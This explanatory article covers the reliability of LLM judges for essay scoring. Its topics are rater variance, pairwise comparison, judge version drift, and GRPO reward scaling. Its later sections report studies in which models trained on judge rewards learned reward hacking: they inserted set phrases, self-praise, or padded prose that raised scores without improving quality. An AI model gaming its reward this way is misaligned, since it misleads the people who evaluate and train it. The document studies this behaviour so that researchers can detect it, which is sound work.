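With a single rater, adding tasks cannot raise the reliability of story scores above 0.79, because it does not reduce the student-by-rater term. That term is small for emails, so adding tasks helps more than adding raters. The same analysis of writer models and scoring prompts would show whether a benchmark needs more essay tasks or more prompts. The estimates are rough because they come from 30 students and two tasks of each kind, so the example supports the method better than it supports the specific numbers.

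When Song and colleagues averaged over two kinds of text, with two tasks of each kind and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for language models. The models differed less from one another than the human raters did in how severely they marked on average, but more in how they ranked the students.

Generalizability theory also requires deciding how far a conclusion should reach. With one story and one language model rater, reliability is 0.39 for judging how well a student writes stories in general. It rises to 0.54 for judging only how well the student did on that particular task, because a talent for the task no longer counts as error. For emails, the figures are 0.29 and 0.65.

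Scoring prompts involve the same choice. If an exam board has one official prompt and cares only about results under it, the model-by-prompt effect is part of what it wants to measure. A researcher's claim that one model writes better than another is broader, so the researcher has to count that effect as error.

### Comparing essays in pairs

Pairwise comparison avoids absolute scores altogether. The judge sees two essays and names the better one, so a lenient prompt has no common number to raise. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, used this method to score student essays, in three steps:

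1. The judge receives the essay task, the rubric and two essays, explains its reasoning and answers "Essay 1", "Essay 2" or "tie". It then judges the same pair in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie.
2. A small neural network called RankNet learns to give each essay a score s from a numerical representation of its text. It adjusts the scores so that the probability of essay i beating essay j, 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), fits the verdicts.
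3. A linear conversion stretches the scores over the official scale, with the weakest essay at the bottom and the best at the top.

The experiments used 5,000 pairs of essays. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed with the order of the essays, and the average QWK for direct and pairwise scoring. In each cell, the first figure is for the original ASAP essays and the second is for TOEFL11.

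| Judge | Verdicts changed | QWK, direct | QWK, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% / 51.4% | 0.43 / 0.13 | 0.62 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% / 39.0% | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% / 23.8% | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.8% / 10.5% | 0.43 / 0.12 | 0.63 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% / 17.0% | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.65 / 0.65 |

Reversing the order of the essays in each pair changed more than half of Mistral-7B's verdicts on TOEFL11. A single verdict from such a judge is unreliable, but the final scores still agreed moderately with the human marks because they combine thousands of verdicts. Using both orders raised Mistral's QWK from 0.51 to 0.54. The gains were smaller for judges less sensitive to order, and GPT-4o mini's QWK fell slightly.

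The large advantage over direct scoring probably overstates the benefit of comparing essays. The final conversion stretches the scores over the whole scale, which corrects much of the offset and compression that lower the QWK of direct scores. RankNet also uses the text of the essays, so it can smooth out inconsistent verdicts. On TOEFL11, the direct scores were unusually poor. GPT-4o mini had a QWK of 0.12, but it and the other small models in Yoshida's experiment reached about 0.6 with a different rubric and conversion. A fairer test would apply the same smoothing and stretching to the direct scores.

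To compare two writer models, a researcher can show the judge both models' essays on the same task twice, swapping the order the second time. This cancels general leniency, and it cancels a preference for the first essay if that preference is equally strong both times. It does not cancel the model-by-prompt interaction, because a wording that makes the judge value long or formal essays still helps the model that writes them. The comparisons in *Behind Aggregate Scores* were pairwise, and the instructions still moved the total by about four points. Shibata and Miyamura did not vary the wording of their prompt, so their results don't show whether pairwise verdicts are less sensitive to wording.

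Comparing essays in pairs also gives no absolute standard. If all the essays are poor, the best one still gets the top score after the conversion. The method is therefore suitable for ranking essays, but not for applying a pass mark unless some of the essays have human marks.

### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison of writer models only if they know how the scores came about. A useful report includes:

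- the full scoring prompt, with the rubric, any examples and the rules for turning replies into scores
- the exact version of the judge, its temperature and reasoning setting, and the date of the runs
- the scale and any conversion
- every prompt tried, including rejected ones, with each model's score under each prompt
- the difference between the models, with an interval across prompts and essay tasks
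- the scores for each criterion, if the rubric has several

The version matters because providers replace their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Brazilian essays, and the average score shifted every time, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. One of the judges became unavailable during the study. Rescoring a fixed set of essays at intervals can reveal such changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift required about 100.

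Listing the rejected prompts guards against a biased choice. In the invented example, someone could favor model A by publishing only the results from prompt 1, or model B by publishing only those from prompt 3. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends choosing a small set of alternative setups in advance and running each at least twice. One repeat of the main setup is not enough, because the share of outcomes that changed on an identical rerun ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the setup. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five reruns and more than one judge.

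The main result of the invented example would fit in two sentences: "Model A scored 0.07 points higher than model B on average over three rubric wordings, with a 95% interval across wordings from −0.51 to 0.64. Model A scored higher under two wordings and model B under one."

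## Using the scores to track or reward a training run

A team training a model to write essays can use a judge's scores to track progress or as a reward. To track progress, it saves copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals and plots the average score of the essays each copy writes. When the scores are used as a reward, the model learns to write essays that score higher. If the judge becomes more lenient halfway through, the plot shows progress that never happened, but training on the reward may hardly change. If the judge gives nearly every essay the same score, the model learns nothing from the reward, though the plot may still look reasonable.

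### Judge updates that look like progress

Checkpoints can be compared in the same way as writer models, but the scoring may be spread over weeks, and a provider can replace the judge in that time. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of five judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 scored 48 reference proposals 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while Qwen 3.6 scored them 0.31 higher than Qwen 3.5. A team whose judge changed this way during a run would have seen scores rise with Qwen or fall with GPT, even if the writing had stayed the same.

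Editing the rubric can have the same effect. Kucia and colleagues' full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's average score on the same ASAP 2.0 essays by 0.34 points. A training team at least knows when it has edited the rubric, whereas a provider may update a model without notice. Using a downloaded open-weight model as the judge avoids this problem.

### Rescoring old essays

To detect a change in the judge, the team can set aside some essays at the start and score them again at every checkpoint. Because those essays never change, any shift in their average score beyond the usual variation between scoring runs must come from the judge or the scoring prompt. In this invented example, the provider updates the judge between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

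| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New essays, average score | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Fixed essays, average score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| New essays, corrected | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The uncorrected scores rose by 0.5 at the update. Scores on the fixed essays rose by 0.3, so the writing improved by only about 0.2, the same as in the previous interval.

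The correction is itself an estimate. If the changes in the fixed essays' scores after the update had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average change estimated from 50 essays would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points, nearly as large as the remaining gain. With 200 essays, the margin would be 0.08. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect an update, but that is too few to measure its effect precisely.

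The fixed essays also need to resemble the new ones in quality. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but strong ones 0.43 higher. If a team switched between judges that differed in this way, and all its fixed essays came from an early, weak checkpoint, it would conclude that the new judge was harsher. It would then raise the scores of its latest, stronger essays, which the switch had already inflated. The team can avoid this by rescoring the saved essays from every checkpoint with the new judge, so that all the scores it compares come from the same version.

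An update can make a judge unusable. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, even though its written reasons still differed between proposals. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend a trial of about 200 requests before adopting a new version. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the team should reject the judge. If the ranking of the texts has changed by more than it does between repeat runs, the team should rescore the old texts. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the team can correct for the shift. Zhang and Yang set their exact thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the order of the checks is more dependable than the thresholds.

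Checking the fixed essays repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A test of an unchanged judge at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so 20 independent tests would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that retesting after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored text multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the claim is true. If the judge is unchanged, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often it is checked. In tests on chatbot replies, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter scoring prompt instead, the method correctly attributed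 the change in scores to the judge rather than the system under evaluation in 110 of 120 runs.

### What a fixed judge and prompt can miss

Even with the same judge and prompt, the score curve can mislead because the essays change. Suppose early checkpoints write plainly, later ones begin every paragraph with a signpost such as "Firstly" or "In conclusion", and the judge scores essays with signposts 0.3 points too high. The curve would rise by 0.3 points even if the arguments didn't improve. Rescoring the early essays wouldn't reveal this bias, because they contain no signposts. In the variance formula for two models, this is a model-by-prompt interaction between checkpoints, and it doesn't cancel when their scores are compared.

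The top of the scale causes the opposite error, where scores level off even if the writing continues to improve. If 80% of a checkpoint's essays get a 5 out of 5 and the rest get a 4, the average is 4.8, and no later checkpoint can gain more than 0.2. Asking the judge to compare essays from two checkpoints directly can reveal differences between essays that would both get a 5.

A second judge helps detect style drift. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check for models trained on rubric scores: every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's responses. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make the gap between the two judges' scores grow during training. If the gap does grow, the model may be learning features that only the training judge rewards.

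But the gap can also grow because one judge spreads its scores more widely. If the same real improvement raises the first judge's score by 0.8 points and the second's by 0.5, the gap grows by 0.3 even though both scores reflect the improvement correctly. A clearer warning is when the second judge's scores level off or fall while the first's keep rising.

### Why a constant offset drops out of the reward

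Many recent experiments use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several essays on the same task, the judge scores them, and the method computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (r − m) / s

Here r is the essay's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training raises the probability of essays with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

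Suppose a different rubric wording stretches every score by a positive factor a and adds a constant b. The group's mean becomes a × m + b and its standard deviation a × s, so the new advantage is

[(a × r + b) − (a × m + b)] / (a × s) = (r − m) / s

This equals the advantage before the change. A judge that scores every essay a point too low therefore gives the same training signal as an accurate one, and so does a judge that halves every difference between essays. The offset can vary between essay tasks, because the method compares only essays on the same task. In practice, programs add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the result slightly inexact.

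The cancellation fails when the reward contains more than the judge's score. If a team subtracts a fixed penalty for essays of the wrong length, halving the judge's scores doubles the relative weight of that penalty. Adding a constant to every score can matter too. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a story writer with a reward multiplied by a factor that increases with length. That factor would also multiply the constant, so a more lenient judge would add more to the rewards of longer stories.

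### Four essays on three scales

Suppose a model writes four essays on one task, and a perfect judge would score them 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.4. The table shows these scores rounded to different step sizes and the resulting advantages. The standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of four, the number of essays, as in the formula in *FairJudge* (2026).

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
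|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in whole points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score in half points | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Score in tenths | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Advantage | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0.00 | 1.60 |

With whole-point scores, the model learns nothing from this group. With half-point scores, it learns to write more like the fourth essay, but the third essay gets the same negative advantage as the first. Scoring in tenths preserves the full order of the essays.

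But real judges make random errors. If each score, given in tenths, has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the judge will put the first two essays in the wrong order about 36% of the time, but the first and last only about 4%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies errors when the essays are equally good. Four essays all worth 4.1 might get 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.2, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These errors would affect the model's training almost as strongly as the real differences in the table. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) also identifies judge noise as harmful to GRPO when it is large compared with the true differences within a group.

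Random errors vary in direction from group to group, so over a long run they mostly slow the learning. On a coarse scale they can even help. If the judge forms an estimate with the same random error and then rounds it to a whole point, the fourth essay gets a 5 about 31% of the time and the third about 2%. Averaging several whole-point scores would recover some of the difference between them, consistent with the evidence on step size that averaging can replace a finer scale. A consistent error is worse. If the judge always swaps the scores of the first and fourth essays, training reinforces the weakest one with an advantage of 1.60.

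*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares reward scales for recommendation lists rather than writing. Rewards based on the share of people who had named an item could give an item named by one person the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with such rewards broke down after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so tiny differences in reward do not always ruin training.

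Ties can waste much of a training run. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that only about 6.5% of groups gave a meaningful signal when a question-answering system was trained with sparse rewards. A judge like Mistral Small 3.2 would cause similar waste. If each essay independently had a 93% chance of getting the most common score, all the essays would get the same score in about three-quarters of groups of four.

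One remedy, used by Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) in *Writer-R1*, is to discard groups with identical rewards and generate new ones. Rajendhran and colleagues noted that a model's stories can receive increasingly similar scores as training continues, so they added a human-written story to each group as a high-scoring example.

### Gains under other judges and human readers

No published experiment appears to have trained an essay-writing model twice, changing only the rubric's wording or only its scale. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) uses rubric rewards, but to train a model that scores essays and writes feedback. The nearest evidence comes from stories and mixed writing tasks.

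Rajendhran and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and a rubric that covers 16 qualities. Zhao and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models on scores from Qwen3-32B. The table shows how other judges and human experts scored the models before and after training.

| Writer model | Who scored the texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS, 9B | GPT-5.4, training rubric | 18.5 | 52.1 |
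| | GPT-5.4, a different rubric | 42.6 | 59.8 |
| Writer-R1, 4B | WritingBench's own scoring model | 0.681 | 0.863 |
| | Four human experts | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Writer-R1, 8B | WritingBench's own scoring model | 0.713 | 0.871 |
| | Four human experts | 0.592 | 0.741 |

The human experts scored the Writer-R1 texts lower overall than the scoring model did, but their scores showed nearly the same improvement. For the smaller trained model, the gain was 0.162 in the experts' scores and 0.182 in the scoring model's. The gains therefore probably don't come only from learning what the scoring model rewards. But part of them comes from giving the trained models a rubric with each request, which the original models did not receive.

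For POLARIS, the training judge favoured the trained model more strongly than human readers did. When Gemini 3 Flash compared stories in pairs, the trained model got a rating of 1419 and the original got 1086, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 87% of comparisons. Two human readers preferred the trained model 67.5% of the time, with a 95% interval from 55% to 80%. The readers saw different prompts and used different criteria, and noise in human ratings pulls any result towards 50%, so the difference may not come only from overfitting to the judge.

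Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of building rubrics. One asked a model for a complete rubric in a single request, and the other collected possible criteria, merged the overlapping ones and then described the score levels. The second method produced a better 4B writing model, which scored 0.863 on WritingBench against 0.766 for the first. But the gap was already 0.097 before the reward stage, which added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. The better rubrics seem to have helped when used to select example texts and guide the writing model, with no visible extra benefit as rewards.

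The choice of training judge can matter more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on medical and scientific questions in runs that differed only in the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply, while scores from a panel of three stronger judges improved much less and then levelled off. On the medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

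A good judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel of three judges applied the rubric to the medical answers, it preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalized errors or irrelevant material.

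Essay rubrics often contain compound criteria, such as "states a counterargument and answers it". A judge may award the point when the essay only states a counterargument. Mahmoud and colleagues found that meeting just part of a compound requirement was the most common failure, at about a third of cases. A model trained on the counterargument criterion could learn to add an unanswered objection to every essay.

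### Padding, set phrases and optimization

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) suggests that some crude tricks no longer work. Walsh and Ivan added different kinds of text to 545 short answers, averaging 54 words, from a test of skills such as teamwork. Their scoring system uses GPT-5-series models to identify features of each answer and a regression to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5.

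| Added text | Average length, words | Average score | Effect in standard deviations (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A formulaic sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

In Walsh and Ivan's tests, meaningless padding left the average score almost unchanged, and duplicating the answer lowered it. In an earlier study they cite, duplication raised the scores from a system not based on large language models by 0.93 points on a 6-point scale. Rewarding a model with scores from a system like Walsh and Ivan's would do little to encourage repetition.

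This is still limited evidence about training. The answers were much shorter than essays, both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and the regression, which was fitted to human ratings, may explain some of the system's robustness. More importantly, the researchers tested only a few chosen additions to existing answers. A training run generates many variations and reinforces whichever ones score higher, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test.

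Training can also exploit small effects. The formulaic sentence raised the average score by only 0.17 points. But suppose four essays are equally good, and the one containing the sentence scores 0.17 higher than the others. Its advantage is 1.73, the same as if the bonus were a full point, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Real differences and random errors within the group would weaken this signal, but they vary from group to group, while the bonus always favours essays with the sentence. Rewriting the answers with longer words raised the average score by 0.11 points, so a model could learn to use longer words in the same way. Rajendhran and colleagues saw something similar with stories, where models trained on the positive criteria wrote overblown prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it to the rubric.

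In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reward includes a known bias. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical tasks and added a bonus whenever a response had a particular surface feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The model's writing also got worse. Its WritingBench score was 4.5 before training. After training on the instruction-following tasks, it was 4.4 without a bias and 3.9 to 4.0 with one.

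The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good responses. On the instruction tasks, it began exploiting favoured words around step 116 but self-praise only around step 478. Phrases such as "on the other hand" plausibly occur more often in good essays than in bad ones, so a model could begin exploiting a judge's preference for them early in training, when the essays are also improving and the rising scores seem justified.

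The padding test is more informative when a team applies it to the trained model's own essays. If phrases such as "on the other hand" have become more frequent, the team can delete them where they add nothing and have the judge score the essays again. It can then give human readers both versions without saying which is which. If the judge's scores fall but the readers see no difference in quality, the model has learned to add phrases that raise its scores without improving the essays.
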